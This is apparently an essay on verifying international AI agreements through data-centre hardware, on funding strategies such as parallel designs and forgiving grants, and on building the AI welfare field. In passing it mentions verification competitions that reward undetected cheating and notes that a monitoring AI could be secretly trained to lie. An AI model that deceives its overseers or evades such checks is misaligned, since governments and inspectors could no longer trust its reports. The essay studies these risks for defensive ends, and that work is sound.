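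Governments have paid for some of the work. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the FlexHEG report. The European institute that hosts Lucid's test site is also government-funded. These are exceptions to the field's dependence on a few philanthropies, but both are small compared with the $30 million over three years that Ammann and Dalrymple want for their on-chip design alone in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. They think companies won't build it without help, because no single company has the skills, money and motive.

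### How much the field has agreed

In the design that most people at the Berkeley workshop accepted, the prover declares what its chips are doing. The verifier checks the declarations with taps, which are devices added to the data centre separately from the chips, and with a secure cluster that lets very little information out. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, and the design is meant to withstand cheating by a great power. Engineers at the workshop became more interested in building small versions of the taps and the secure cluster, partly because they could use parts already on sale.

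The field seems to be settling on this design. Amodo's pilot, Cankaya's system and the proposal for fibre taps all use parts of it, and Longview's conditions favour devices that engineers can add to existing chips. The field has perhaps 50 people, so the 40 at one workshop could have included most of them, though some surely came from outside it.

Unlike the Berkeley workshop, which aimed to agree on a plan, the May workshop aimed to bring in researchers from computer security. Its speakers covered confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation, analogue sensors and the mathematical checking of hardware designs, and the organisers concluded that a trustworthy system would probably combine several of these. Amodo is building much of the Berkeley design but wants other teams to produce rival designs.

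Lucid Computing's test site is the best evidence of support for a different design. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, running live work. Lucid will try to verify where the chips are, what work they are doing and which model they have loaded. To do so, it combines a tamper-resistant identity for each server with power readings, confidential computing and a programmable network card. Unlike the Berkeley design, Lucid's relies partly on features of the chips themselves and never stores a full copy of the network traffic.

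The arrangement for testing is as important as the design. The host institute's team won't show Lucid its plan of attack in advance, and both sides agreed before the testing how to publish the results. Lucid had no results when it described the project, so this is still a promise. It also admitted that 16 chips are far from a leading AI cluster and that nobody has worked out how to scale up to 100,000. Still, few of the fields in this history had funded opponents with a guaranteed right to publish so early.

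The Berkeley design has not yet faced such a test. Lucid cites an assessment by Amodo which found that the recomputation algorithms had advanced well, but that work on securing the recomputation servers, confirming that taps are correctly installed and protecting the site was behind schedule. Nobody had begun to attack a recomputation system. The Berkeley agreement is better described as a preference than a decision, because the field has kept its alternatives. Dropping them now would be premature convergence.

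The experiments differ in method, but nearly all use Nvidia chips, from the A100s in the power study to Amodo's H200s and Lucid's H100s. An agreement with China would also have to cover chips that Chinese companies design, and nobody in this group seems to be testing those. People at the Berkeley workshop discussed when and how to bring in Chinese researchers, and found that mainland China had essentially no community working on AI verification for treaties. They designed a system that both sides should be able to trust, but had almost no help from Chinese researchers. In the test-ban talks, Soviet experts took part from the start and argued about the instruments. The process was slow and often unfair, but the Americans learned which evidence the Soviets would dispute.

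### After "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about AI systems that do AI research. They warned that progress might speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country would slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow the whole field. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the total later reached 1,171. Signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

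The letter doesn't mention chips or data centres, but people working on verification saw it as an opportunity. Amodo replied that verification technology was the kind of tool the signatories wanted, and asked companies and governments to say which claims mattered most, because some tools can check several rules and others only one. For six years, researchers in the field had mostly guessed what their eventual users would want.

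IFP responded to the request by proposing a programme for the US government. The programme would be run by a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy, led partly by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. The consortium would buy shared hardware, award prizes and build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. In its largest competition, teams would run real AI work on small clusters, make mock agreements with each other and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching a cheat. IFP also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to run a verification programme modelled on Project Vela. Like IFP's programme, much of the published response to the letter has consisted of proposals.

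Some public funding for related research predates the letter. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), announced on 1 June with the National Science Foundation, covers interpretability, the control of AI systems and their resistance to attack. These subjects concern how models behave, so the programme doesn't fill the gap that IFP describes. But its organisers plan to revise its 15 research challenges every six months and could add verification.

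In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China warn each other about AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Beijing hadn't said whether it accepted, and the proposal left out export controls on chips. An alert system would need much less verification than a limit on AI development, because a country could send a warning without opening its data centres. If talks continue in this direction, governments may first ask for simpler verification than the field is building.

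Two November proposals differ considerably from the Berkeley design. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who had been at the Berkeley workshop, give the example of a company that cuts the share of its computing used to make AI more capable from 64 to 19 per cent. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year.

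An auditor of these reports would need to know what a computation was for, so the reports are a useful test of the assumptions the field has built into its first designs.

### The assumptions most likely to harden

The RAND report covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and most of the experiments assume that the verifier knows where the chips are. This approach is reasonable while the biggest models need enormous sites, which are hard to hide. It would fail if companies could train leading models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Harack and colleagues already assume that this will become possible, and that better algorithms may sharply reduce the computing needed. A clear demonstration of such training at full scale would raise the expected cost of verification, because every extra building needs its own taps, guards and meters.

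The technical methods can do little to find hidden sites. IFP would leave that to intelligence agencies, which would track chips and power supplies. The discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme showed that accurate instruments can miss a programme if they are only allowed at declared sites. AI verification researchers have recognised this problem from the beginning, though far fewer people seem to be working on it than on recomputation.

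Retrofitting existing data centres with new devices makes sense if an agreement may come within a year or two, since the UN brief expects advanced on-chip methods to take a few years to develop and install widely. But the same argument can be made every year. In 2028 it may again seem too late to start on a new chip, even if a design begun in 2025 would have been ready by then. A field could stay with retrofits for a decade without anybody deciding that they were better.

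Three developments could overturn the preference for retrofits. Lucid says the hardest parts of scaling up are the number of devices and confirming that they are installed, so its tests might show that retrofits don't work for very large clusters. Baker's memory challenges might make most retrofits unnecessary. A chipmaker might also adopt a guarantee processor for commercial reasons, such as protecting its customers' models from theft. That would give the on-chip design the buyers it now lacks, though rival states would still have to trust the factory.

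Many participants in the May workshop favoured starting with inference, by proving which model is running, because current methods can probably do this and companies have a use for it. Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype that would tie a model's outputs to a particular set of weights, the numbers that define the model. Customers might pay for the same assurance. Verification of training has fewer obvious buyers, so research on it depends more on governments and philanthropists. Research on inference could therefore get further ahead, even if nobody thinks inference matters more.

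Lui objected that a system which only checks inference could support a ban on training but not a limit on it. The November proposals raise a further problem. An AI system that does research is a running model, so most of its work is inference. A data centre could therefore pass an "inference only" test without cheating while using nearly all its computing to design the next generation of AI, which is what worried the people who signed the July letter. If governments decide to limit automated research, the claim that the field can most easily verify may be of little use to them.

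Recomputation could still help, because it can confirm that the recorded inputs and outputs are genuine. Someone would then have to read them and judge whether they came from research or customer service, and no company would let a rival's inspectors do that. IFP suggests that an AI system both sides trust could read them, give a one-line answer and then wipe its memory. This would need some of the equipment in the Berkeley design, including the secure cluster. It would also need a model that neither side could have secretly trained to lie. Interpretability researchers and people who test AI models for deception know more about that problem than the hardware engineers do.

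## Ways of funding and training that keep options open

Nobody can test an AI verification system in a real treaty until such a treaty exists, so funders have to decide how many designs to pay for without knowing which will work. They also decide how long grants last, who reviews proposals and whom newcomers learn from. Economists have tested some of these choices carefully, but others have little more than a plausible argument behind them.

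### Paying for several designs at once

The economist Richard Nelson made the best-known case for parallel projects in 1961, after studying weapons development at RAND. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) explains his example of a new fighter aircraft. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40 per cent chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Finishing a poor design takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build one prototype or several, and it then finishes a good design if it has one.

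With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. With two, the chance that both designs are poor is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, and the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million. The second prototype therefore saves $2 million and about seven months. The last column of the table adds Nelson's assumed cost of delay, $1 million for every month the project takes.

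| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

Building three prototypes at once is best under Nelson's assumption. Scherer added an option Nelson had left out, which is to try designs in turn and stop at the first good one. This plan is the cheapest and the slowest, and with these figures it becomes the best of the five if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

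Nelson (1959) argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody is sure which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. AI verification clearly meets the first two conditions and probably the third, since a prototype network tap costs far less than fitting taps to every large data centre.

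The American atomic bomb programme shows how unreliable early rankings can be. It began with five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. Scherer notes that the methods' apparent ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were one of the two favourites in December 1941, but they proved too difficult, and officials cancelled the plant in November 1942. Poorer countries later preferred them. An official who funded only one favourite at the end of 1941 could easily have chosen the wrong one for the war.

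The bomb programme could afford to pursue several methods at full scale, but a small research funder has to divide a fixed budget. Suppose one verification design would have a 40 per cent chance of success with all the money, while three designs would each have a 20 per cent chance with a third of it. If the three succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. Splitting the money gives better odds than backing one design only if each of the three has a chance above about 16 per cent.

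That calculation depends heavily on the designs being independent. Suppose all three rely on a shared assumption, such as that inspectors will know where every data centre is, and that assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If each design has a 40 per cent chance of working when the assumption is true, each still has a 20 per cent chance overall. But the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6³), or 39 per cent, so the whole gain is lost. Replacing one of the three with a design that doesn't rely on the assumption, and also has a 20 per cent chance of working, raises the figure to about 46 per cent.

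Funders can create shared assumptions without noticing. The Commission on Government Procurement (1972), which reviewed how the US government bought equipment, criticised agencies that fixed the technical approach before inviting companies to compete, because the competing designs then differed only slightly. Longview's requirement that designs work on current hardware carried a similar risk.

Nelson argues from a calculation, and there is less evidence from real programmes. Scherer cites successes with parallel projects, from Edison's lamp filaments to nylon, but knows of no systematic evidence on how often organisations use them. That makes it hard to tell how many parallel programmes wasted their money.

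### Longer and more forgiving grants

In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the NIH to support three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third anyway, knowing that the NIH would probably end his funding if it failed. It worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

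Most scientists would probably have taken the advice. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, examined whether more forgiving funding encourages such gambles. They studied 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, appointed between 1993 and 1995. Appointments typically last five years, and the institute usually renews them at least once. The first review is lenient, scientists can change projects freely, and anyone who isn't renewed gets two more years of funding while winding down. A standard NIH grant funds a particular project for three to five years, and the agency is less forgiving of failure when it decides on renewal.

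The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses people it expects to do well, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared its scientists with 393 winners of early-career prizes, most of whom still needed NIH money. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled the Howard Hughes scientists', left out 49 people with no close counterpart, and measured how each group's output changed.

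On the preferred estimate, an appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 per cent, and the number in the most-cited 1 per cent by 97 per cent. The appointees also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. This increase in failures is the most persuasive result, because the institute's skill at picking good scientists would not by itself explain it. The appointees also changed topic more than the prize winners did.

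Statistical adjustment cannot rule out that the institute's judges picked people who were about to take risks anyway. The appointees also had generous budgets, and published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues question how far the programme could expand, because its detailed feedback takes a lot of eminent scientists' time.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, separated the effect of a grant's length from the choice of scientist by asking American professors how they would respond to an imaginary grant of random size and length. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured ones. Changing a grant by a realistic 15 to 30 per cent shifted the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

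By contrast, research on the European Research Council, which *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises, found that early-career winners of its grants took more risks than unsuccessful applicants, while advanced-stage winners did not. The results aren't directly comparable, because the American professors said what they would do and the European research looked at what people did. The council also seemed to penalise risky proposals when choosing whom to fund, which would limit the benefit.

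The National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of the NIH, has adopted more flexible grants, which it says now make up more than 60 per cent of its standard-sized research awards. The Good Science Project, which campaigns for better science funding, has called for a small randomised trial comparing the flexible grants with ordinary ones.

For a young safety field, how long forgiving grants take to work may matter more than how large their effect is. The Howard Hughes scientists began to pull ahead only four or five years after their appointment, so these grants suit slow work, like designing a new chip, but would do little for a system that negotiators might want in two years. Many newcomers to AI verification are on fellowships lasting a few months, so a secure job might encourage them to take risks more than a slightly longer grant would.

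### Outside reviewers

In a field of perhaps 50 people, reviewers have often worked with the applicants. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment relevant to whether outsiders would judge differently. In it, 142 researchers each scored 15 medical proposals, assigned at random from a set of 150. Nobody knew who had written or reviewed which proposal.

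Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The gap between close and distant reviewers was 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, enough to move a proposal by more than 30 places in the ranking on average. The researchers think experts notice more faults. Reviewers also marked down the most novel proposals, though the researchers couldn't rule out that those proposals were less promising.

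Outsiders don't necessarily make better decisions. Boudreau and colleagues thought the experts' ranking of the best proposals was more meaningful than the average of a larger, less expert group. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Their knowledge at least made up for the bias, so replacing them with impartial reviewers might make decisions worse. However, Li told the American Economic Association that a "clubby" field might put students off entering it.

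Outsiders are probably most useful for reviewing the call for proposals before anyone applies. A cryptographer or a former weapons inspector may be unable to judge whether a particular tap will work, but could notice that the call excludes a whole class of designs. Neither experiment tested this kind of review.

### Grants for newcomers from other disciplines

Researchers who change discipline early in their careers are at a disadvantage. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, analysed 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American university between 2013 and 2023. About 38 per cent of applicants wanted to change subject. The average move lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 per cent, after allowing for grades and other differences. Students who had changed subject took longer to graduate, published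 and were cited at about the same rate as the others, and were no more likely to produce exceptional work.

These results describe individual careers, and a newcomer with an ordinary career can still bring a field a method it lacked. The outsiders who moved into biomedical subfields after a star scientist died wrote unusually influential papers. The case for reserving some grants for newcomers is that they bear the disadvantages of switching while the field gets much of the benefit. Nobody has tested whether reserved grants benefit the field in this way. Any such grants should allow extra time for retraining, because the slower graduation suggests that newcomers need it.

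Introductions may help too. Xiang and colleagues estimate that a recommendation from someone in the new field removed about three-quarters of the admission penalty, though the main version of this estimate was not statistically significant. A verification fellowship could pair a newcomer with a researcher before the newcomer competes for a job or grant.

A field that recruits adventurous researchers also needs to keep them. *Science Utopia?* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with language models playing the scientists, communities with many explorers began with more varied research but ended with less, because explorers kept losing funding and dropping out. Simulated researchers who moved cautiously beyond their existing expertise did better. The simulation is weak evidence about real scientists, but the same thing could plausibly happen to anyone whose fellowship ends before an unusual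 project has produced results.

### Hiring people to break the designs

Adversarial testing is useful in a field with no real cheats to learn from. Lucid's arrangement with its attackers also keeps the field from relying only on a company's claims about its own product.

There doesn't seem to be a good comparison between fields that paid for attackers and similar fields that did not. Paying for attackers may also have limits, since the early tiger teams in computer security broke into every system they tried, which helped nobody choose between them. A funder would learn more by giving attackers the same budget and time against each rival design and comparing how far they got. Someone other than the designers also needs to pay the attackers, since the designers would otherwise be paying for bad news about their own work.

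### Mentors and problem lists

The studies of doctoral students suggest that mentors from different backgrounds can help, but they are weak evidence about a 12-week fellowship. Giving each fellow two mentors would also use up scarce time. It would take less time to keep one main mentor and add a few meetings with someone who prefers a rival design. For example, a fellow working on network taps might meet a researcher who thinks memory challenges would make taps unnecessary.

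A published list of open problems helps newcomers find useful work, but an old list can keep sending them to questions that no longer matter. If each item had an expiry date, somebody would have to defend it or remove it. The closest example is the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research first published in 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes a revision with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The revision added society's ability to cope with AI failures as a fourth main area and gave more attention to models that anyone can download and to AI systems that undermine human control.

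The revision shows that a large group can update its priorities within a year, though there is no evidence yet that researchers changed their work in response. The main changes were additions. If a list only grows, newcomers are still asked to work on everything its founders chose, so an expiry date is useful mainly if problems come off the list by default.

### Choosing when to narrow

In Nelson's account, the Air Force stops paying for most designs after the prototype tests, and much of the saving comes from stopping then. A research funder could likewise announce in advance when it will choose which approaches to keep funding, and which tests it will use. Unpopular approaches would then keep their funding until the tests, and the funder wouldn't have to support every approach indefinitely.

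Project management research offers some support for the idea. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, a study of real projects, shows that managers can collect economic information to help them decide how long to keep a second approach going. This decision is harder in a scientific field, which seldom has one manager or one test. Setting a date to choose between designs without a good test would be worse than setting no date, because the funder would back whichever design was most popular at the time.

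Funders can choose one design without abandoning the rest. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) proposes that they set aside a fixed percentage of their budgets for programmes that challenge a field's basic assumptions. The proposal is untested, and nobody knows the right percentage. But even a small reserve would keep a few people working on an alternative, and they could train others if the main design failed.

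### The case for agreeing early

A very small field may have too few people and too little money to pursue many approaches at once. If a working prototype needs ten people, a field of 50 can build up to five designs. If the field divides itself evenly among ten designs, each team has five people and none finishes. If one good test cluster costs tens of millions of dollars, dividing the money among several teams may leave none of them able to buy one.

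Agreement also makes results comparable. The phage researchers gained a great deal from working on the same seven viruses. Casper and Mindermann argue that companies and countries can share most safety research without losing much competitive advantage. A treaty requires still more agreement, because two governments can't check each other with instruments that only one of them accepts. Companies that build data centres will also want to know which connections and records to provide, and may do nothing until the researchers agree.

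An ordinary design that is ready by a deadline can be more useful than an excellent one that is late. Suppose the field could have a system in 18 months that would catch a given violation 70 per cent of the time, or one in three years that would catch it 90 per cent of the time. If governments want a system in two years, waiting for the better one makes sense only if the chance that they will still be interested a year later is above 70 ÷ 90, or about 78 per cent. Few people who follow arms control would be that confident. Using the earlier system could also reveal problems that no laboratory would find, and governments that had grown used to inspections might accept better ones later.

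The argument for concentrating on one design is strong when governments have a real date in mind and researchers have tested the design that will be ready. It is also strong when the rival designs are about equally good, since choosing the wrong one does little harm, or when replacing the first system would be cheap. It is much weaker when the field is guessing about the date. Within months, new data undermined the Geneva experts' plan for a seismic network.

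The reasons for agreeing early often apply to only part of the work. Teams can share a test cluster, a format for recording what chips have done, and a set of standard attacks while they continue to build different systems.

### Hardware verification

On that view, a verification funder with a few million dollars should probably pay for shared equipment first and then for two or three designs. Scherer's analysis supports funding several designs more strongly here than for fighter aircraft. An air force needs only one successful fighter, so a second success is mostly wasted. But if two verification methods succeed, such as taps and memory challenges, a treaty could use both, and a cheater would have to defeat both.

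Funders should choose designs that would fail for different reasons. Two teams building taps would both fail if inspectors couldn't be sure that every cable had one, whereas a team working on memory challenges would not. At least one grant should go to finding undeclared sites, which neither method can do, and another to work on chips other than Nvidia's.

The Singapore Consensus could help the field find the Chinese researchers it lacks. Its contributors include people from Huawei, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as well as James Petrie, who helped propose the sealed guarantee processor. People who already work together on the Consensus could start a joint list of verification problems.

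Funders shouldn't narrow the field until hired attackers have tested at least two designs under similar conditions. If governments asked for a system sooner, choosing the best-tested design immediately would be reasonable, provided the agreement set a date for reviewing the instruments.

### AI welfare

AI welfare is a smaller and more philosophical field than AI safety. Its researchers ask whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and what people would owe them if so. An Effective Altruism Forum user, guneyulasturker, was planning an organisation to build the field and asked on the forum which mistakes AI safety field-builders had made and how to avoid repeating them. They cited a common complaint that AI safety's training programmes cater too much to researchers. They also said more people were working on digital sentience after recent grants from Longview.

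The would-be founder later reported that they had applied for a grant to start an organisation but received money for a career change instead. They then joined an existing group, and thought this was for the best. They may be right, but the case is a small example of how a funder can decide how many independent groups a field has.

A commenter gave a more serious answer to the question about mistakes. They argued that researchers on AI safety, and now AI welfare, too readily assume that any capable AI will resemble an animal, with a single point of view and a drive to survive, and called this a "dangerously narrow frame". Evolution gave animals those features, but engineers could organise intelligence quite differently, perhaps including systems incapable of suffering.

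If the commenter is right, the animal-like picture is a shared assumption that removes the benefit of parallel projects. Ten groups could study ten possible signs of suffering and all be looking for the wrong thing. Even funders who don't accept the criticism could test it with a small grant, because much of the work needs salaries and not a data centre. They could pay one group to study what welfare would mean for AI systems made of many separate parts with no single point of view.

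Nelson's plan transfers less well because it requires a test that separates good designs from poor ones, and there is no agreed way to tell whether an AI system suffers. There would therefore be little reason to set a date for narrowing, unless a company or a law needed a provisional rule. Hired critics could still be useful. If someone proposes a test for sentience, a funder could pay a programmer to write the simplest program that passes it. If a trivial program passed, the test would need more work.

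AI welfare is under some time pressure because, as guneyulasturker pointed out, the public is already forming views on it, and communication about it can sound fringe. Whoever writes the first widely used guide to AI welfare may have as much influence as the first bioethics textbook did, so the guide should explain the disagreement about animal-like minds instead of taking a side in its definitions. The field will also need people who can write for the public and run organisations, and advisers from neuroscience and animal welfare, whose knowledge it can't easily replace.
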